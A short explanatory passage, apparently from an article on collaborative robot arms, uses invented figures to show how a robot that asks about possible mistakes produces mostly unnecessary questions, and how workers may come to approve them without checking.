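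Questions can become a nuisance, however. Suppose, with invented figures, that an arm makes a mistake in 5% of its movements, and that the software asks a question after 80% of the mistakes and 10% of the correct movements. Over 1,000 movements, it will ask 135 questions, and 95 of them, about 70%, will be unnecessary because the movement was correct. Participants in the live test took such questions as a sign of an attentive teammate, but they heard them for less than an hour. A worker who hears several every shift may start saying "yes, fine" before looking at the box.
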